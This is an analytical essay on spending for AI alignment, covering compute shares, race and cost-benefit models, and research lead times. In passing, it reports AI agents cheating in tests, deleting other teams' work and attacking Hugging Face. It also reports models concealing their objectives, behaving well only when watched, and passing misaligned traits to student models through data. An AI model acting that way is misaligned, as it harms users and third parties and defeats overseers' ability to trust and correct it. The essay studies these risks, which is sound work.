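The amount spent on safety can also grow when its share of spending does not. At Anthropic's current spending rate, even the low end of the estimate for safety is larger than the company's entire compute bill three years earlier, in 2023, which Epoch AI puts at $433 million. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and safety spending would grow at the same pace if its share stayed fixed. That can be encouraging if alignment needs a certain amount of computing, but it is less so if the work gets harder as models get stronger, because the compute for everything else grows just as fast.

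### What counts as safety

Training a model to be helpful is the hardest case to classify. Developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, then train the model to give answers like those. This is alignment in an ordinary sense, because the model then does more of what its users intend. But the same training turns a text predictor into a product, so a company with no interest in safety would pay for it anyway. A company that counts it as safety work can report a much larger safety share without changing what its researchers do.

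Imagine a company that divides 100 units of research compute in the following way:

- 60 units on general training to predict text
- 24 units on training models to reason
- 10 units on training them to follow instructions
- 4 units on monitoring, security and tests for misuse
- 2 units on studying whether models pursue hidden aims

Counting only the last item gives a share of 2%. Adding the monitoring, security and misuse work raises it to 6%, and adding instruction-following raises it to 16%. The highest figure is eight times the lowest, even though the hypothetical company does the same research in each case.

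A company can also do a great deal of monitoring without changing its research share. A system that scans customers' conversations for signs of an attack runs alongside the product, so its computing may count as a cost of serving customers. Security spending, which goes largely on staff and equipment, may stop a thief from copying a model, but it doesn't give the model better aims. Anthropic organises the summary of its voluntary commitments around safety, security and responsible development. All of that is worth paying for, but the combined category is too broad for estimating how much goes to alignment.

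A narrow definition would understate the effort, because people on ordinary product teams also find and fix deceptive behaviour. Their work may be a large part of why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had low rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. The most useful figure for the argument about redirecting investment would be the amount spent, by any team, on making models behave well where nobody is checking. The 6% is probably too high an estimate of that amount, since it covers safety more generally, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

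### Staff and philanthropic money

Headcounts suggest a small field. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave an explicitly rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred at most. She compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. Her estimate is close to the 300 alignment researchers that Aschenbrenner counted in 2023, but the two definitions differ too much to show that the field hasn't grown.

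Headcount has always been an imperfect measure of investment in alignment, because many engineers work on both safety and capabilities, and it is becoming less accurate as researchers hand work to AI agents. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A small safety team with a large compute budget could soon do more than a much larger team without one. Safety's share of compute is therefore more informative than its share of staff, although people still have to decide what the agents should study and whether to believe the results.

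Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropy. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped the groups that this money supports and puts the total at $2.879 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of the funding to a small circle that includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. If a few people supply most of the money, the whole field could be affected if one of them changes their mind.

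The total is much less useful as a measure of spending on alignment, because it mixes past grants with projected ones. Weiss-Blatt is interested in the influence of a movement, so she reasonably includes groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. As a result, an unknown part of the money has nothing to do with research. The new total is nearly three times her earlier one of more than $1 billion, but giving may not have grown that much, since at least part of the new total is still to come.

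Even with these problems, the map gives a sense of scale. Spread over five years, the full $2.879 billion would be less than $0.6 billion a year. That is near the low end of the estimates for the safety compute of Anthropic alone, and much of the philanthropic money goes to other things. Decisions inside a few companies therefore affect the total more than most donors can. Donors matter most for work that companies have little reason to fund, or that people will trust only if outsiders do it.

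### Why a race might keep the share low

The present shortfall would matter less if companies raised the safety share on their own as their models became more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives one reason to doubt that they would. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

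Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking is the better option whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader must therefore limit its safety to

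s = Δ/e

unless its lead is at least as large as e, in which case it can afford full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead allows full safety. Neither team wants a disaster in either case. The danger comes from a narrow lead and from how much each team minds losing.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams and greater enmity can each raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This suggests that the disclosures companies have begun to make, such as OpenAI's publication of its loss data, could add to the danger. However, the model leaves out binding agreements, and in practice teams may need shared measurements before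 they can agree on anything.

Some evidence about company leaders fits the model. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has talked at length with Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, he describes all three as very competitive and says each believes AI is safest if he gets there first. That belief is a kind of enmity in the model's sense, and it can coexist with sincere worry about disaster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads the prospectus as showing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

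The model is also much simpler than the industry. It has one race and one winner, while real companies release a new AI system every few months and can recover from falling behind. And it assumes that safety work always slows a company down, which defenders of the market dispute.

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) model a race in which the problem has a different source. A developer bears the full burden of its own caution but would suffer only part of the harm that caution prevents. The others who would suffer have no say in how careful the developer is.

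In simplified terms, a precaution benefits society if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, but it benefits the developer financially only if it costs less than the developer's share of that harm. For example, if a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, a developer that would bear 10% of the harm would spend $1 billion to save itself $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. It would have one only if it bore more than 20% of the harm.

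For the worst accidents, f is probably very small, because a company can lose no more than it has. Insurance does not solve this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies therefore have the weakest financial reason to prevent the accidents that would do the most damage to everyone else.

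The two models lead to different remedies. If rivalry is the main problem, companies need larger leads, fewer rivals or an agreement that binds them all. If the main problem is that other people bear the harm, making developers pay for more of it would help even if they kept competing just as hard.

### What customers will pay for

The opposing argument is that nobody wants to buy an unreliable agent, so competition pushes companies to spend more on safety. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its work on safety and building models that appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. If he is right, companies recover part of what they spend on safety as revenue.

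The argument gets stronger as agents do longer jobs. A person can check a chatbot's answer in a minute, but a company that leaves an agent alone with its files for a day needs to trust it. An agent that deletes another team's work, like the one in Gray Swan's tests, immediately costs the customer money. Anthropic also has many large customers. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million. A buyer of that size can run its own tests and switch to a competitor.

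The prospectus gives some support to this view. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to safety, so it evidently does not expect the commitment to put them off. It also treats misaligned models as a risk to its business. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing, including the risk that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A company that expects such an incident to hurt its business has a commercial reason to prevent it.

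How much customers will pay for this is less clear. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which he attributes mainly to the practical quality of its models compared with those of its rivals. Price matters too, and customers who want honest agents may still buy less honest ones that are cheap and good enough for the job. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". And Google sells Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated far more often in Gray Swan's tests than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

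### What customers are likely to miss

Customers reward good behaviour that they can observe, but some of the most serious problems are hard to observe. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that the company may therefore get worse at measuring their alignment. If the developer has trouble telling a well-aligned model from one that only behaves well when watched, a customer has little chance. Both models would sell equally well, so competition would favour the cheaper way of producing good test results.

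Some failures happen before a model reaches customers. Anthropic warns that misaligned models inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Outside buyers may never see the model responsible, and if they eventually notice a flaw in the finished product, several generations of models could already share it.

The market also mostly fails to punish harm to outsiders. Hugging Face was not the customer of the OpenAI agents that attacked it, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling an order. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. This emphasis is not surprising, because the rules for selling shares exist to protect investors, and the company therefore has to account for their losses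 in detail.

Customers sometimes want fewer safeguards, too. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The refusal lost Anthropic a large customer, and Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute might lead others to delay or cancel purchases.

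Competition will probably raise spending on the parts of alignment that make agents dependable at work. It gives companies much less reason to study concealed aims in AI systems, protect people who aren't their customers, or prevent kinds of disasters that have never happened. A company can still choose to do these things. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and its seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. This lets its leaders spend more on safety than customers reward, but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

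Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone mainly changes who leads, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. That argument is much weaker against a modest change in how a company divides its compute. If Anthropic doubled its safety share from 6% to 12% of research compute, the share left for everything else would fall from 94% to 88%, a cut of about 6%. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would make up that loss in about two and a half weeks.

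## How much spending on alignment would be worth its cost

Doubling Anthropic's safety share would cost the company little, but the extra spending also has to reduce risk. Economists would increase spending until another dollar removes only a dollar's worth of risk.

Additional spending on alignment is worth its cost only if each extra dollar removes at least a dollar's worth of risk. Suppose the first billion dollars removes risk worth $10 billion, and the second removes risk worth $0.5 billion. Together they remove risk worth $10.5 billion, far more than the $2 billion spent, but the second billion isn't worth spending because it costs twice as much as the risk it removes.

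### What removing a risk is worth

American regulators put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million. This isn't the price of any particular person. It is a way of adding up what people will pay for small reductions in danger. If 100 people each pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and save, on average, one life among them. For each person, then:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

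Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, compares with American GDP per person of about $86,000. Spending more than a year's income is more reasonable than it sounds, because people would pay once and gain decades of life. Spread over 20 years, the sum is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also draws a comparison with covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

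None of this shows that spending on safety works. A person might pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk and still be right to refuse a $50 device that does nothing to reduce it. If a safety programme removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth at most $10,000 per person. In his slides, Jones calls the calculation incomplete because it leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk, which his model includes.

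### Jones's model

In the model, existential risk is the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones includes both misaligned AI and misuse, such as an AI-designed virus, so his totals cover more than alignment.

A typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of life after that, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

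u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

In this formula for the economic test, the left side is what the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is what they gain from the lower risk.

Jones links spending to risk with the function

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The calculation gives no value to future generations.

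| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

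Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, which exceeds all private American investment in AI in 2025.

In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk, either because the risk is tiny or because spending does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount in Jones's baseline case drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

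### Checking the result in dollars

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check because the cost is four times the benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $136,000 at today's income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income over ten years when he works out how much risk the spending removes, but over one year when he weighs lives against consumption, so he counts ten years of spending as one year's cost. Matching the units has the same effect on the baseline as making the assumed risk ten times smaller. His 15.8% is then the right answer for a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%. At a risk of 1%, with the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero. Spending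 is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and his main simulations never use a risk above 2%.

With this correction, very large spending is justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed. Many AI researchers think it is. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, the corrected model still supports spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year.

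### How the utility function changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. It arrives with probability p₁, takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂, and has harmful goals from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later, and with probability p₄ the AI can't be corrected. The chance of catastrophe is

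p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is about 19%.

In these calculations, growth stays at 1.75% a year if humans remain in charge, but could reach 5 to 40% after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would no longer hold the economy back. The calculations leave out the possibility that people keep control and still get much of the growth.

How much risk is acceptable depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. When θ is higher, satisfaction has a ceiling, so even fabulous wealth can't make up for a small chance of losing everything. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, Growiec and Prettner get the following limits:

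| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They consider 1.5 realistic. But the very low limit at 1.5 also depends on where their formula sets the minimum level of consumption, at which life has no value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible satisfaction, so growth can add almost nothing. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

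Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to avoid the danger altogether. When θ is 1, escaping a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Even if p₃ and p₄ were only 1% each, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption. They compare these sums with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and conclude that underinvestment is colossal.

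The comparison is dated, since Anthropic's safety compute alone is now probably worth at least ten times as much. A bigger problem is that Growiec and Prettner don't model how spending affects risk. They show that a solution would be extremely valuable, but people are underinvesting in one only if money can buy at least part of it.

### What a dollar of safety spending buys

Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 American lives on average, which is worth $340 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. Any programme that achieves this for less is worth its cost, even counting only the benefit to Americans.

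In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP of $31 trillion lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which implies a price of about $1.2 trillion per 0.01 point. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, gets between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for the same reduction. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has reduced the risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and divides the community's cost by that reduction. Even the top of his range is about a thousandth of Jones's price.

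Nobody has measured how much spending on alignment lowers the risk from AI. As Sempere points out, a randomised trial would require several copies of the world, some with the spending and some without. Researchers can count papers or useful findings instead, but they then have to guess how much each one lowers the risk.

The two prices could both be roughly right for different amounts of money, because funders can usually take the best opportunities first. Jones's function assumes that returns fall only slowly as spending grows. In his baseline, the first dollar removes only twice as much risk as a dollar spent after the country has put a year's GDP into the problem. His model is therefore a poor guide to whether the next few billion dollars would do much good, which is the question companies and governments face.

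Suppose instead that the first step of 0.01 points costs $1 billion, the second costs $2 billion, and the price keeps doubling. A country that values each step at $340 billion should buy nine of them, for a total of $511 billion. If the first step cost $1.2 trillion, the country should buy none, even though the danger and the value of life would be the same.

Safety spending appears far more effective in a newer model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month takeoff in which an AI company moves compute from customers to safety. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points from spending a year's GDP in Jones's baseline.

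Gan didn't measure this effectiveness either. He chose it to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a safer regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction he interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause. He also assumes that safety learning would continue at half its initial rate without any dedicated compute. He presents the results as consequences of these judgments, and they don't provide evidence that the judgments are right.

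Some economists doubt that we can buy safety without affecting how fast AI develops. Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. Lashkari similarly notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect the speed of AI development. If they are right, a research budget understates the cost of safety because it leaves out the benefits of AI that people would have to postpone. Gans goes too far if he means that research can't help at all, because researchers can at least find out which systems are dangerous.

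Spending could also do harm. In a forum thread on Jones's paper, *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, one commenter worries that a sudden $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than no money. Jones considers that sum easy to justify and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. But $100 billion is roughly 60 to 200 times the estimated value of Anthropic's safety compute, and a field of a few hundred people could not absorb it quickly.

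### Judgments about the risk and about whose lives count

The size of the danger is also a matter of judgment. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%, including 0.38% from a group of superforecasters. Lashkari warns that survey wording and expert overconfidence may distort the numbers. Averaging more opinions would not remove a bias the experts share.

A few critics question whether superintelligent AI would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume this harm and leave out the incentives a misaligned AI would have to help or hurt humans. Gans argues that people won't threaten an AI they find economically valuable, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. But an AI might harm people even if they don't threaten it. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, it uses the energy and materials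 that humans need to live.

Governments don't always spend as if every life were worth $10 million. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) generously puts American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion, and estimates that it lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, less than a tenth of the value Jones uses. This may only show that governments neglect rare disasters. Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that voters can tell whether their governments are spending enough.

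By contrast, Jones's best share nearly doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5%, when he counts as many future people as are alive today. Counting trillions of possible descendants makes almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that requires such extreme sacrifices from people now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

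Donors face a stricter test than governments because they can save lives in other ways. Another commenter in the forum thread points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, and those charities could save as many for $4 billion. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore pay no more than that for each such reduction. In the example with doubling prices, that donor would stop after three steps, having spent $7 billion, while the American government would continue until it had spent $511 billion. Sempere's whole range of prices is below $4 billion, so if his guesses are right, at least some safety work passes even the donor's test.

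### What a shorter window changes

Preventing a nearer danger is worth more because people would lose more years of life. Jones values a life at $7.5 million if the danger is ten years away, and the same rule gives $8.75 million at five years and $5 million at 20. The cost is also spread over fewer years. He finds that the best share of GDP to spend each year is 16.9% with five years to go and 10.2% with 20. With matched units and a risk of 5%, the share falls more steeply, from about 17% with five years to go to about 8% with ten and 1.5% with 20.

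A shorter window also leaves less time for spending to reduce risk. In Jones's published results, five years of spending totals about 0.8 of a year's GDP and removes 44% of the removable risk, while twenty years of spending totals two years' GDP and removes 76%.

Even these figures overstate the value of late spending, because Jones treats a dollar in the final year as being as useful as a dollar in the first. Money spent near the end of the window can't help if the work has a long lead time. With a window of five years and a lead time of two, only spending in the first three years can help. If the window is only 18 months, the same work would finish too late, and the best amount to spend on it is zero, however great the danger. The money should then go to work with a shorter lead time.

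Gan also finds that a company should do more of its safety work early in the takeoff period. In his model, safety knowledge reduces all the danger that comes after it, so a discovery in the first month protects the whole period, while one in the seventeenth protects only the end. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the company's models are weaker.

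## How long redirected money takes to make AI systems safer

Different ways of redirecting investment may produce results years apart. A company that gives its safety team more of its own chips can start new experiments within days, but a government that founds a research institute needs a director, staff, computers and a plan before the institute can produce any findings.

Redirected money takes effect in four stages: funders decide to move it, recipients use it to hire researchers and buy computing time, the researchers do their work, and developers build the results into models that people use. The time the first stage takes is the delay d in the earlier formula, and the other three stages make up the lead time L. A month lost at any stage increases the risk of being too late by the same amount.

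### Deciding and recruiting

Company leaders can decide quickly. About two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei promised to redouble Anthropic's safety work. A legislature that passes one budget a year can easily take longer.

Recruiting takes months even when the organisation, the mentors and the money are already in place. MATS, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety research, closed applications on 7 June for a ten-week course that ran from 28 September to 4 December, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Promising fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Somebody who applied in June 2026 and got an extension would finish it between June and December 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human researchers that year.

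Fellows do useful work well before they finish. Research projects in Anthropic's own fellowship last four months. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and more than 40% then joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. But these programmes choose people who already have most of the skills they need, and training someone from scratch takes much longer.

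A lack of money is not keeping the programmes small. MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, so a thousand fellows would cost about $30 million for ten weeks, before housing, travel and staff. That $30 million is under 3% of the middle estimate for Anthropic's yearly spending on safety compute. Yet *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of over 600 former fellows from many programmes, which is still fewer than a thousand.

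Mentors are harder to find. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a few research groups, and teaching takes time away from their own research. A rapid expansion could therefore slow the field down before it speeds it up. MATS now plans three cohorts a year, and its *Find your fit in AI safety research* calls the bottleneck "increasingly organizational". MATS has opened a track for people who want to found new organisations.

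A new organisation can raise a lot of money and stay small, so funds raised are a poor guide to the number of people at work. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees in spring 2026, or $60 million per employee. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, gives these figures and reports that the company's public output consisted of a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. The company is secretive and may want to stay small, so this doesn't show that its research has failed.

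### Getting computing time

Anthropic has sometimes obtained computing capacity faster than a fellowship can train a researcher. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the dates of the company's largest contracts. Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026 for a term that began in April, and with Amazon in April for one that began in May. Its contract with Microsoft took a year to start, from November 2025 to November 2026. The machines may not all be ready when a contract begins, and Microsoft has told investors that some of the capacity it rents is running late.

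Computing power costs more when a company needs it quickly. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company named its expensive short-term computing deals as one of the two main causes. A safety programme that needs new machines would also have to pay more or wait longer, unless it took over machines from another team.

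### Research steps that cannot run side by side

Some research takes a minimum amount of time, called serial time, however many people work on it, because each step needs the result of the one before. One example starts with a project by Anthropic's fellows, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student share a base model.

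Suppose a company that trains new models on data from older ones wants to protect itself against this effect. It might proceed as follows, with durations invented for illustration:

1. Give some older models known flaws, train students on their output, and see which flaws pass on (2 months).
2. Study those students to find out how the flaws get through (3 months).
3. Design a remedy for that route, such as taking the data from an unrelated model (3 months).
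4. Use the remedy in a full-size training run and test the finished model (4 months).

The steps must be done in order and take 12 months in total. A second team can't study the students before they exist, or test a remedy before someone has designed it. More chips can shorten a training run somewhat, and AI researchers might shorten every step, but hiring more people wouldn't bring step 4 forward to the first month.

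Most research mixes serial work with work that teams can share. If S is the serial time and P is the time one team would need for the rest, then n teams need

S + P/n

If a project involves 12 months of work that must be done in sequence and another 12 months of work that can be divided evenly among teams, one team takes 24 months to finish it, two teams take 18 and four take 15. Even a thousand teams would take just over 12 months.

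Extra teams are still valuable because they can test different remedies at the same time. If each remedy has a 30% chance of working, five teams testing unrelated remedies have an 83% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The research takes as long as before but is much more likely to succeed. The gain is smaller when all five teams share the same assumptions, because similar remedies would often fail together.

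### From a finding to a released model

The time between publishing a method and using it varies from months to years. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgments of their behaviour. More than four years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for outside developers. By contrast, Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers, filters that block requests for help with things like chemical weapons, in January 2025 and was using them to guard Claude Opus 4 by May.

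Much of the first delay was further research, since the original experiments trained simulated robots and game-playing programs, and experiments on language models came later. Anthropic could adopt the classifiers quickly partly because they check a model's inputs and outputs, so adding them didn't require changing how the model itself behaves. A method that changes the first stage of training has to wait for the next big training run.

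Some developers may have nobody to adopt the results of safety research. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found that DeepSeek and xAI had practically no safety teams, judging by public information. Research at other companies makes a developer's models safer only if someone at that developer reads it and has the authority to use it.

### A worked example

Suppose a new alignment programme takes 6 months for the decision, 9 to recruit people and obtain compute, 24 for research and 6 for adoption. These numbers are illustrative, but 9 months for recruitment and compute is plausible because MATS takes 6 months from its application deadline to the end of its course. The second column halves the research time. The third describes an emergency project that uses the company's existing staff and chips and a nearly finished method.

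| Stage | New programme | Research time halved | Emergency project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Recruiting and obtaining compute | 9 months | 9 months | 1 month |
| Research | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Adoption | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Total | 45 months | 33 months | 12 months |
| Finished, if it starts in January 2027 | September 2030 | September 2029 | December 2027 |

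If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, the new programme finishes 33 months too late, or 21 months too late if the research time is halved. If AI arrives in 2038, Toby Ord's median, both versions finish more than seven years early. Halving the research time makes a late programme on time only if AI arrives in the year between the two finishing dates. If there is a 10% chance of AI arriving in that year, the faster research raises the chance of finishing on time by 10 percentage points.

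Halving the time may also be impossible. If 12 of the 24 months are work that must be done in sequence, two teams would cut the total from 45 months to 39, and adding more teams could not bring it below 33. A funder worried about 2027 would do better to look for projects like the one in the last column. There are probably few of them, since each needs a method that is almost ready and a company willing to use it.

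### Why a later start can cost more

So far, a year's delay has made the results a year late. It could also make the task itself longer. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, show how this happens in an economic model of clean and dirty technology. Scientists in the model choose each period which of the two to improve, and they go where they expect the larger profit. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

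(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The subscripts stand for clean and dirty. For each sector, η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of its product, L is its number of workers, and A is its current level of technology. α is a constant between 0 and 1. The last two ratios favour the more advanced sector, because scientists there build on better technology and sell to a larger market. The price ratio favours the less advanced sector, because its products are scarcer.

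If buyers can easily replace dirty products with clean ones, the more advanced sector, which is the dirty one, attracts all the scientists. Its lead then grows, giving the next period's scientists even more reason to join it. A subsidy for clean research can break this pattern, and it can be temporary because scientists will stay in the clean sector by choice once its technology is advanced enough.

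Delay lets the gap grow. Suppose dirty technology is four times as advanced as clean technology, and whichever sector has the scientists doubles its level every two years. A subsidy that starts now moves them all to the clean sector, which catches up in four years. If the subsidy starts two years late, the gap has grown to eightfold and takes six years to close. Clean technology then catches up eight years from now instead of four, so a two-year delay sets it back four years. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the economy grows more slowly while clean technology catches up, so a larger gap also means a longer period of slow growth.

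Like the dirty sector, capability research has the larger market, the better tools and most of the researchers, and each success attracts more money. But in the model, all scientists switch sectors at once and without difficulty. Real researchers need retraining, and nobody expects all of them to leave capability work. If only a few move, capabilities keep advancing and alignment may never catch up.

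More fundamentally, alignment can't replace capability the way clean energy can replace dirty energy. Someone who hires an AI agent to write software needs it to be both able and trustworthy. Economists call such goods complements, and for them the model gives the opposite result. The less advanced sector attracts the scientists because its scarce product sells at a high price, and it catches up without a subsidy. This resembles the argument that customers will pay companies to make agents reliable.

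When clean and dirty production are complements, dirty production in the model still grows alongside clean production, and only an end to economic growth prevents an environmental disaster. That conclusion need not apply to AI, because the purpose of alignment is to make capable systems less dangerous, whereas clean technology in the model does not reduce the pollution from each unit of dirty production.

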